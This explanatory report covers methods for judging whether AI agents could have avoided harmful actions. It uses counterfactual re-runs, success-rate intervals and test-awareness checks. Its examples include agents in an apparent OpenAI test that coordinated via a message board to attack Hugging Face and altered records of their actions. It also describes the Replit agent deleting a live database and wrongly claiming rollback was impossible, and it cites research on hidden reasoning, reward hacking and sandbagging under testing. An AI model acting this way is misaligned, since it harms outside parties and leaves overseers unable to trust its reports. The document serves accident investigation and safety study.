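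It is also uncertain whether a warning would have helped. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software repository as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. A warning from an agent in July might have received the same response, or it might have prompted a closer look.

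### What one refusal proves about the others

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them soon joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. METR also describes one agent that decided not to participate. In METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, the agent noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and resolved to avoid it.

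If the agent that refused ran on the same snapshot as those that joined the attack, nothing in the weights made refusal impossible in every context. That rules out a very strong excuse, but it doesn't show that the other agents could have refused in their own contexts. METR doesn't specify which model the refusing agent used, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model, so it was probably that one.

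The argument is much weaker evidence about any particular agent that joined, because copies of a model share weights but not contexts. By 11 July the agents had different tasks and remaining budgets, and had received different messages for several days. Some had accepted assignments from other agents. The agent that refused seems to have encountered the attack as somebody else's suspicious activity. An agent that had worked with the attackers for two days, and had just received a request for help from one of them, could have been much less likely to refuse, even with identical weights.

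The high rate of joining measures the agents' disposition, not their ability. The several hundred agents that joined also aren't independent observations. They read one another's messages, so the first agents' participation became part of the context for the rest, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason for taking part.

The agents that didn't join are weaker evidence than they might seem. At most 53 of the 533 stayed out, and an agent could have done so because it was busy with another project or its run had ended. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents, and its final search for transcripts picked out those that had interacted with the message board. If an agent considered breaking into an outside system, decided against it and never used the board, its transcript is probably missing.

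Agents that showed restraint while they were involved provide better evidence. One had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked for consent on the message board, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). A different agent held a stolen key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It wrote that doing so was outside its task and ethically risky. As far as METR knows, it never did, although it carried on with the rest of the attack.

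These agents could recognise a limit and keep to it during the attack, with its pressures already in their contexts. This does not prove that they could have abandoned the attack altogether, but it is stronger evidence for that than the behaviour of an agent that never joined.

Several agents had identical tasks, so investigators could make a closer comparison by looking for two that had also read much the same messages before one joined and the other didn't. A direct test would be to restart an agent from just before it joined, with a short instruction to stay within the authorised systems. The original task included a similar instruction to use only the specified flaw, but it presented other methods as grounds for failing the test, not as forbidden. Nobody could run the direct test on the main model during the investigation because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated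 that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Much of this evidence is reasoning that agents wrote before acting, so its value depends on how closely that reasoning matches what drove their actions. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may be quite different for the agents of 2026, but the result shows that a model can use information without mentioning it in its reasoning.

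Training can also affect how openly a model writes about its plans. A 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that an OpenAI agent planned in its written reasoning to cheat on a test by skipping checks of its code. When developers penalised such reasoning in training, models could learn to hide the undesirable behaviour instead of giving it up. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. METR isn't sure, but suggests this might help explain why agents that worked hard to change the record of their actions made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. If so, the Hugging Face transcripts may show the agents' plans more openly than transcripts from a model trained differently.

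An investigator judging feasibility can often use an agent's written reasoning without settling why the agent acted. Once an agent has written that Hugging Face is outside the authorised scope, that sentence is in its context for the next step, which is enough to meet the information condition whether or not it influenced the decision. The explanation that followed, that the agent continued because its peers were doing so, is less reliable because it is a claim about what caused the action.

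The absence of a risk from the log is weaker evidence of what the model considered than a mention would be. At step 9, the bookkeeping firm's agent wrote that export_cache looked like another old cache, and it mentioned no risk. Given Chen and colleagues' result, the investigators can't infer from this that the possibility of valuable contents played no part in the model's processing. They don't need to know whether it did to apply the rule, because the agent had reason to check either way.

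An agent's written reasoning can also be sincere but wrong. The Hugging Face agents repeatedly wrote that the scorer would reject the data they had worked out, and they organised days of work around this mistake. If one of them had written that attacking Hugging Face was its only way to pass, the transcript would have been good evidence that it was acting on that assumption, but poor evidence that it had no other options.

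### What an agent claims afterwards

Agents make similar mistakes when asked after an accident what was possible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, described on social media how Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him it could not undo the deletion by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

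The agent's statement was about the platform, so anyone could check it there. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up data that he could still recover. An investigator who believed it would have recorded that nothing could be done after the deletion, and missed a step that could have reduced the harm. The agent itself may not have been able to perform the rollback, because its tools may not have included the button that works for the account's owner.

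An agent can also make the opposite mistake and apologise for skipping a backup that it could never have made. Both kinds of answer are useful mainly for suggesting what to check. If the bookkeeping firm's agent claims that it had nowhere to put a copy of export_cache, the disk reading from step 4 is strong evidence against that claim, and the server's record for step 9 can settle the question. If it claims that it could easily have copied the folder, the investigators have no record to check that against, because the agent never copied anything during the run.

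## What can re-running the agent show?

The investigators can test whether the bookkeeping firm's agent could have copied export_cache by re-running the agent from step 9. They restore the situation, give the agent the recorded results of its earlier commands, let the model act again, supply results for its new commands, and score the outcome. A mistake at any of these stages can leave them testing a different agent or a different server.

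### Restoring the situation at step 9

The investigators should start the re-run just before the decision point instead of repeating the whole job. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses re-runs to trace failures to what an agent's context contained, notes that a full rerun is costly and may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. For example, the firm's agent might free 40 gigabytes elsewhere and never reach export_cache.

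At step 9 the agent wrote that the folder was safe to remove, then ran the command that deleted it. If the investigators restart the agent after it has written this, they will mostly see it carry out a decision it has already made. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then issues the refund. Shah argues that the refund command shouldn't be blamed, because it only carries out the decision from the step before. The firm should therefore start its re-run before the agent writes anything at step 9.

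The transcript supplies the context up to that point, but restoring the server takes more work. The investigators need a replica with the two cache folders already gone, the second disk as full as it was on Tuesday, and a substitute for export_cache. The search index still holds the file names and sizes, so they can build a folder of dummy files to match. An agent that lists the folder will see what it would have seen on Tuesday, but it will find nonsense if it opens a file.

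*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a test of how well models diagnose failed runs, rebuilds the environment by repeating every recorded action from the start. It continues only if each result matches the record byte for byte. This works in its simulated back office for an online shop, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. On a real server, the timestamps alone would break the match. The firm should put the recorded results into the agent's context and repeat the commands only to check the replica for differences that matter.

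Restored copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original, so they need to be compared with it too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. They restored each state five times and ran a fixed script from it, with no language model involved. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed, and restoring it removed every difference. The final score never changed, so comparing only final scores would have missed the problem.

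To estimate how often the agent makes a copy, the firm needs each possible tool result to be as likely in the replica as it was on the real server. The firm doesn't need to reproduce Tuesday's run exactly.

### Letting the agent continue

The investigators now run the same model snapshot again, with the same scaffold and sampling settings. If it issues a command that it never ran on Tuesday, the log has no result to return. The investigators can run the command on the replica, use software to imitate a result, or refuse it. Mahale wants every tool to carry a label stating whether it has outside effects and whether anyone can undo them. A re-run could then refuse calls to the dangerous tools and record each refusal, instead of silently substituting a made-up result.

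The replica can run a copy command, but if the agent asks the employee a question, there is no recorded answer to give it. Her answer today may differ from the one she would have given then, because she now knows what was in the folder. The investigators could script both a quick yes and a reply from someone who has looked inside the folder, then report the results for each.

Each run should continue until the agent finishes or reaches its limit of 40 steps, because the agent might list the folder at step 11 instead of step 9. The investigators then note whether the agent took the precaution before deleting the folder, and whether a complete set of the records still exists at the end. Software can check both points by using the commands and the files. Shah prefers fixed rules like these to a model acting as judge, because the judge's errors would add noise to the results.

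### Disposition, ability and effect

Shah defines five interventions that an investigator can make at a chosen step before letting the agent continue:

- redraw the action, with nothing else changed
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the context
- switch to another model from that step on

Shah designed these methods to find the step that caused a failure, and doesn't apply them to precautions. But three of them can be used to answer the questions that a rule about feasible precautions raises. Redrawing the action without telling the agent what to do measures its disposition to take the precaution. Adding an instruction to the context measures its ability to take it. Forcing the action measures the precaution's effect.

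Suppose the firm runs each test 50 times from step 9, with these invented results:

| Intervention | What it measures | Listing the contents | Making a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Disposition | The agent lists them in 12 of 50 runs | The agent makes one in 0 of 50 runs |
| Add an instruction | Ability | Not tested, since the agent ran a similar command at step 6 | The agent makes one in 47 of 50 runs |
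| Force the action | Effect | The records survive in 15 of 50 runs | The records survive in 50 of 50 runs |

Each rate comes from 50 runs, so its margin of error is several percentage points or more, but the difference in backup rates is too large for that to matter. An investigator who only redrew the action would have seen no backups and might have concluded that the agent couldn't make one, although it nearly always did when given a short instruction.

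The investigators should still read the three instructed runs that produced no backup. Refusals don't count as attempts, but if the copying stopped halfway, the runs count as failures and the success rate is 94%.

The forced backup worked every time, but the investigators wrote the command, so this is no evidence of the agent's skill. It does show that a complete copy on the second disk would have saved the records whatever the agent did next. Forced listing was much less effective. In 35 runs the agent deleted the folder even though it had several hundred file names with the customer's name in its context, so missing information was only part of the problem.

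A forced action can also give the agent a hint. If the investigators copy the folder to a destination named only_customer_records, the agent will see that name. Canale and Soulis reduce this risk by discarding explanations attached to a forced action and shortening its other text, so that the agent sees almost nothing except the action's effect on the environment.

They also subtract the successes that the agent would have had without the change. Their score for replacing the action at step t with a new action a′ is:

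score(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

Here Y_j is 1 if run j succeeds and 0 if it fails, k is the number of runs of each kind, and a_t is the agent's original action. The second term acts as a placebo, because those runs go through the same restart with nothing replaced. For the firm it is zero, because the original action deleted the only copy of the records and no continuation could save them. The effects are 30 percentage points for the listing and 100 for the backup. The placebo would matter more at an earlier step. If the investigators forced a more detailed listing at step 6, for instance, the agent might have looked inside the folder at step 9 even without it.

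In Canale and Soulis's own experiment, each of 13 other models chose one replacement action per run for 62 failed runs. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, so a single different step can often rescue a long run. Five of the runs still failed whichever model chose the action. That doesn't prove that no action would have worked, and the firm should be equally cautious if it forces a precaution in a re-run and the precaution has no effect.

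Forced listings may also work less well than listings the agent chooses. An agent that decides to look inside a folder may first write that it has doubts, which would then be in its context when the file names appear. If chosen listings worked only as often as forced ones, they would save the records in about 7% of unchanged re-runs (24% × 30%). The true figure could be higher, and the investigators can check it by scoring the 12 runs in which the agent listed the contents itself.

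The remaining interventions matter less here. Changing the folder's name in the output of step 6, for example from export_cache to export_2015, would show how much the word "cache" contributed to the deletion. Switching to another model would mainly provide evidence about that model.

### Why an irrelevant step can appear to matter

The investigators may also want to know whether the agent had a better chance to protect the records before step 9. They could redraw step 4, where the agent listed the disks, and let it continue, but this would redraw every later step too. In some runs the agent would look inside export_cache at step 9 and keep it, so step 4 would appear to affect the outcome even if listing the disks had nothing to do with the loss.

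Shah deals with this through a point-of-commitment rule. The investigator redraws each step, measures how far the average outcome moves from the recorded one, and selects the latest step for which the confidence interval (the range of plausible values for that shift) excludes zero. This is the last step where a new decision can rescue the run. At step 10 the firm's folder is gone and the agent cannot recover it, so the rule should select step 9. With few re-runs the rule could miss that step, because if new decisions there rarely rescue the run, the shift is hard to distinguish from zero.

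Mahale proposes holding the later randomness fixed instead. The two measures of step k's effect are:

TE_marg(k) = E[Y | redraw step k, then redraw all later steps] − y

TE_crn(k) = E[Y | redraw step k, then reuse the recorded random numbers] − y

TE is the total effect, E is the average over re-runs, Y is the outcome score and y is the score in the recorded run. Shah's rule uses the first measure, which Mahale calls marginal. The second measure uses common random numbers, a standard technique in simulation.

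Mahale's coin-toss process shows the difference. In full it has four steps:

a_0, a_1 and a_2 are fair coin tosses, scored 0 or 1

a_3 = a_1 with probability 0.9, and 1 − a_1 otherwise

y = 0.5 × a_1 + 0.5 × a_3

Only a_1 and a_3 affect the outcome. In the recorded run the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y was 1. The measures come out as follows:

| Step | Role | TE_marg | TE_crn |
|---|---|---|---|
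| a_0 | Inert | −0.50 | 0 |
| a_1 | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| a_2 | Inert | −0.05 | 0 |
| a_3 | Usually copies a_1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Redrawing the inert a_0 also redraws a_1, so both steps score −0.50. Mahale proves that the two marginal scores are equal for every possible recorded run of this process, so extra re-runs would never distinguish the two steps.

If the analyst holds the later randomness fixed, every inert step scores zero, but a step that scores zero may still have had influence. In the 10% of runs where a_3 reverses a_1, the decisive step also scores zero because its two contributions to y cancel. If the analyst instead keeps a_3 at its recorded value and redraws only a_1, the average outcome in those runs changes by 0.25.

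Mahale also warns that a step scores zero if it comes out the same way on every redraw, because the test then includes no alternative to compare it with. None of the firm's 50 redraws included a backup, so they provide no evidence about what a backup would have achieved, and the investigators had to force one.

In 60 recorded runs of the coin process, Shah's point-of-commitment rule always selected a_3, while Mahale's measure, which uses common random numbers, gave a_1 the largest effect in 52. Mahale doesn't conclude that Shah is wrong. Shah's rule locates where the outcome became inevitable, and Mahale's measure identifies the step whose action made the difference. To judge feasibility, the firm mostly needs the point of commitment, because it marks the agent's last chance to act. Mahale's measure would be more useful for finding out whether the choice at step 6 to list only names and sizes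 led to the deletion.

The firm can't apply that measure, because its log has no random numbers. Even if the log had them, the method would be harder to apply to language models than to coins. A changed command changes the context, which shifts the probabilities of later tokens, so the same random number may select a different token. In Mahale's simulation with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, when about 18% of the probability moved to other tokens, reusing the random number selected the same token 41% of the time. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the rate could be as low as 0.4%. Another sampling method keeps the rate at 82% for any vocabulary size, but it also needs the token probabilities from the original run.

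Both papers are single-author preprints that tested their methods on synthetic processes with known answers. Shah calls for measuring how often a replay reproduces the agent's original action but, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, does not report a figure for it. The coin process proves that the marginal measure can mislead, but how often it does so for real agents is unknown.

### When the replica differs from the real system

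In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far re-run results can be from real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release.

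Their largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the re-run environment and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which they have since corrected.

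The agent listed the folder's contents in 12 of the bookkeeping firm's 50 re-runs from step 9, but the firm can't check that rate against real runs because it has only one from that step. If logs of the agent's earlier clean-up jobs survive, the firm could test the replica by re-running those jobs. It would have reason to distrust the replica if the agent looked inside folders before deleting them far more often in the re-runs than in the original jobs.

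Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. Williams and colleagues also used a language model to imitate tool results in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model then compared real and simulated continuations and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons when the imitator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

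An imitated result can be realistic but wrong. If an imitator returns "copy complete" for every copy command, all the instructed re-runs will appear to succeed, even if the real transfer would have hit a time limit. To test ability, the firm has to run the copy on real disks of similar speed, under the scaffold's actual limits. Imitation is safer for measuring disposition, because investigators then mainly need to know whether the agent issues the command.

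### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the re-run as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. They also report that Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

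Re-runs are harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests are, because they start from real work. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated continuations of such conversations. But those simulations added only one reply to a chat. The firm's agent may work for another 31 steps in the replica, and if it opens a file full of nonsense, it has good reason to suspect a test.

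An agent that recognises it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

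Experiments that alter a model's internal activity point to a larger effect, but they are hard to interpret. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that strengthening or weakening the internal signs of test awareness changed models' safety behaviour, and that the effect differed between models. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues suppressed neurons in QwQ-32B that were linked to statements about being tested. The model then refused fewer requests, even in runs where it had made no such statement. The statements accounted for only 4 to 10% of the drop. About half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusal, so an experiment like this can make a model less cautious for reasons unrelated to whether it recognises the test.

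Searching the re-run transcripts for remarks about tests is a weak check on whether the agent recognized the re-run as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks from most of the open-weight models it examined in agent scenarios, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal activity that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it studied.

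The bias could go in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The firm's agent might list more folders than it did on the real server, or delete more freely, so the 12 listings in 50 are an uncertain measure of its disposition. The 47 successful backups are more reliable evidence of its ability, because recognising a test wouldn't give the agent a skill it lacked. A low success rate would be harder to interpret, since models can deliberately underperform when they recognise a test.

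The investigators can check whether the agent could have recognized the re-runs as tests by mixing their transcripts with transcripts of ordinary jobs and asking a separate copy of the model which ones are tests. Li and colleagues treat a model's answers to such direct questions as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. If the copy can't tell the two sets apart, recognition is unlikely to explain the results. If it can, the investigators should look for the details that distinguish the re-runs, starting with the dummy files.

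## How many re-runs are needed?

When the bookkeeping firm re-ran its agent from step 9, the agent listed the contents of export_cache in 12 of 50 runs. When instructed to make a backup, it made a complete one in 47 of 50. Another 50 runs of each kind would probably give slightly different results, so the investigators need to know how much the counts could vary by chance alone.

### Why identical re-runs differ

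Most of the variation comes from drawing tokens at random. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but the same prompt can still produce different replies.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a model's scores can shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server's chips add numbers.

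The lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

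Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In the lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a reproducible reply can slow every other request in its batch and cut the server's total output by 56%, which may be why operators mostly keep this mode for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) and *Detent* (2026) propose ways to recover the lost speed, but an agent that causes an accident today probably ran on ordinary kernels.

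Rounding changes a token's probability most when the model has a serious alternative to that token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran small models 50 times in each set-up and measured how far each token's probability moved. It moved noticeably when it was between about 10% and 90%, and hardly at all when it was close to 0% or 100%. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, raising one score by 0.1 lifts a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but one of 99% only to 99.1%. Fu and colleagues used a single chip at a time, and variation may be greater for large models that run on many.

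The firm doesn't need to remove this variation, because Tuesday's run was subject to it too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identical output from a stable distribution, in which individual replies differ but each kind of outcome keeps the same frequency. The firm needs only a stable distribution, and trying to force identical outputs could spoil the test, because setting the temperature to zero would change the agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), one coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero.

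With batch-invariant kernels and unchanging tool results, reusing one random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) would make all 50 re-runs identical, so the firm would have one observation instead of 50. It should use a new seed for each run and record it.

### How one token changes a whole run

Small differences grow because each token depends on the ones before it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of an agent asked to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework. Both ran at temperature zero, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other continued with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

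Most runs separate even earlier. For one of the agents in the study, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at temperature 1. Runs still separated at temperature zero, but later, at a median of token 56.

Many of these splits lead to different actions. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a product-documentation agent 739 questions ten times each and compared the 8,092 pairs of runs that gave different answers to the same question. In 20% of these pairs, the runs first differed in how many searches the agent sent at the start. Only 18% of the pairs had the same searches and differed just in the written answer. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate office software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications, where an early difference can affect more later decisions.

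An average over many runs varies much less than a single run. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, partly because the set has only 30 problems. When they sampled tokens at random and averaged 64 runs, the standard deviation of that average across six set-ups was about 0.4 points. The firm can therefore expect a reasonably stable rate over many re-runs, even if no single one reproduces Tuesday's run.

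### From a count to a rate

A single re-run neither proves nor refutes an ability. If the agent's success rate is 95%, it will probably make the backup, but an agent with a 20% success rate would also make it one time in five. A failed attempt doesn't rule out a 95% success rate, because an agent with that rate still fails one time in 20.

With more runs, the investigators can calculate a range of plausible rates. For x successes in n independent runs, the Wilson interval, a standard method, is:

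p̂ = x/n

lower, upper = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Over many uses, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For the 12 listings in 50 runs, the formula gives (0.278 ± 0.124)/1.077, or about 14% to 37%. For the 47 instructed backups, it gives about 84% to 98%.

A simpler formula, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. It would put the upper limit for the backups above 100%. For the 50 re-runs in which nobody mentioned a backup and the agent never made one, it would give an interval of exactly zero, as if 50 runs could prove that something never happens. A better calculation asks how high the true rate could be before 50 misses in a row became very unlikely:

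(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 50 runs includes a backup, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p, the probability that a run includes one, is 5.8%. For n runs without a backup, the bound is about 3/n. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 such runs.

Extra runs narrow an interval slowly. These are the intervals for agents that succeed in 90 to 94% of their runs:

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
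|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 47 of 50 | 84% to 98% |
| 188 of 200 | 90% to 97% |

Quadrupling the number of runs makes the interval roughly half as wide. The interval accounts only for random variation between runs, so if the replica copies files faster than the firm's server did, 10,000 runs would give a very precise estimate of the wrong rate.

### "It happened at least once"

One successful run among many is not enough to conclude that the precaution was feasible. If an agent's success rate is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a success rate of only 2% therefore has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 runs.

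Testing a long list of precautions makes this worse. Suppose the investigators test 20 precautions five times each, and each precaution has a 10% chance of success per run. Each then has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once, so about eight of the 20 will appear feasible.

Requiring success in every run is misleading in the other direction. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed is p^k, so an agent that makes the backup 94% of the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs. Someone who wanted to excuse the agent could keep re-running it until it failed.

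The gap is large for real agents too. The agent that Gupta and colleagues tested found the correct page in 61.5% of runs. Over ten runs per question, it found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and every time for only 50.9%. One of the coding agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If the agent had only one chance in the harmful run, the average-attempt figure is the relevant one.

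### What success rate should count as feasible?

The firm still has to decide how high the instructed success rate must be. The cut-offs of 0.1% to 1% that some machine-learning researchers use for capability are far too low, because they suit a model that can make many attempts. With a threshold just above 50%, the firm would fault the agent for omitting precautions that would have failed nearly half the time. A threshold of 99% would excuse the agent for omitting a backup that it makes successfully 19 times out of 20. It would also be very hard to show that an agent met this threshold, because investigators would need 299 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was above 99%.

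Whether the agent could have taken a precaution is a separate question from whether the precaution was worth attempting. One could argue for a lower threshold when the precaution takes little effort and the possible loss is severe, since a 30% chance of saving eleven years of records is easily worth one command. But if the firm uses a single threshold and reports the measured rate beside it, readers can weigh the effort against the possible loss themselves. The drawback is that the agent escapes fault for skipping a low-effort precaution that was unlikely to work. If the firm finds that unacceptable, it can name such precautions in its rule and require the agent to attempt them.

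Suppose the firm sets the threshold at 80%, high enough that an attempt would very probably have worked. It must also decide how sure it wants to be that the agent meets this threshold. If it requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 80%, the agent needs at least 46 successes in 50 runs or 172 in 200. The agent passes with 47 in 50, but the same result would be inconclusive with a threshold of 90%, because the interval of 84% to 98% includes rates above and below it.

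The number of runs needed depends mainly on how far the agent's true rate is from the threshold. This table shows how often agents would pass the 80% test:

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 50 runs | Chance of passing with 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 43% | 97% |
| 94% | 82% | Nearly 100% |

Fifty runs are reasonable if the investigators expect the agent to succeed almost every time. If its true success rate is 90%, fifty runs will more often than not fail to show that it meets the threshold. Figures from benchmark studies can't replace this calculation. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that about nine runs per agent can detect an improvement of two percentage points, but each of their runs covers 500 tasks, whereas the firm is testing one decision.

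### Precautions with several steps

To make a backup, the agent has to check the free space, start the copy, wait for it to finish, compare the copy with the original and only then delete the folder. The chance that the whole backup works is the chance that the first step works, times the chance that the second works given that the first did, and so on. If each of the five steps has a 95% chance of working once the earlier ones have, the backup works 0.95^5, or 77%, of the time. It would miss the firm's 80% threshold even though every step meets it. With ten such steps, the figure would be 60%.

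The agent may do better if it notices a mistake and tries again. If it could retry each of the five steps once, with the same 95% chance each time, the backup would succeed almost 99% of the time. But some failures recur on every attempt, such as a timeout when the limit is too short for a 38-gigabyte copy.

The investigators should therefore test the whole precaution from step 9, with the agent's actual limits, and apply the threshold to that result. The 47 successes in 50 were complete backups, so that result already accounts for these risks. Testing each command separately would have missed failures that occur only when the agent combines them, such as deleting the folder before the copy has finished.

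### Fixing the threshold and the number of runs beforehand

An investigator who has already seen 47 successes in 50 re-runs can choose the verdict by choosing the threshold. The agent counts as able to make the backup if the threshold is 80%, but its ability remains unproven if the threshold is 90%. Because both are defensible, the firm should choose one before the first re-run. Ideally, it would have set the threshold in its standing rule before the accident.

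The number of runs should also be set in advance. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and investigators will call it reliable if it succeeds in five runs out of five. The agent has a 3% chance of passing. If they run up to ten batches of five and stop at the first perfect one, its chance rises to 27%. Adding runs is legitimate if the plan says when to add them and the final calculation includes every run.

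The plan should also list the precautions, because the more of them the firm tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. If the firm tests 20 precautions whose true success rates are all exactly 80%, the chance that at least one passes is about 31%, although each alone has only a 2% chance. A common correction is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of precautions, which makes each test stricter and so requires more runs.

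Mahale showed this kind of discipline. He published the full plan for an experiment he couldn't yet run, including a safeguard he had since removed because it was wrong. When he checked his coin-toss process, an event that should occur in 10% of runs occurred in only 18 of 300 (6%), a gap that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. He could have drawn new random seeds and reported a result closer to 10%, but he kept the original ones and reported the discrepancy.

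## What if the model has since been updated or withdrawn?

The bookkeeping firm's re-runs are evidence about Tuesday's agent because they used the same model snapshot in the same scaffold. An insurer that reopens the case a year later may be unable to repeat them. The developer may have withdrawn the snapshot, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, or the product name may now refer to a different system.

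### What can change under one name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish changes to the model, changes to the system around it, and differences between the places where people use it, such as a chatbot and an API (the interface through which software calls the model). Many of these changes can happen without a new name, and several could have mattered at step 9:

| What changes | Example | Possible effect at step 9 |
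|---|---|---|
| Weights | An alias now points to a newer snapshot | Any skill or tendency may differ |
| System prompt | A new instruction limits the text between tool calls | The agent may write down fewer doubts before it deletes |
| Default reasoning effort | The default drops from high to medium | The agent may consider fewer alternatives |
| Safety filters | A new classifier blocks some commands | The deletion or the copy may not run |
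| Tools | Commands get a longer time limit | A 38-gigabyte copy may finish instead of timing out |
| Serving software | A new router sends requests to different servers | Some replies may be worse for no visible reason |

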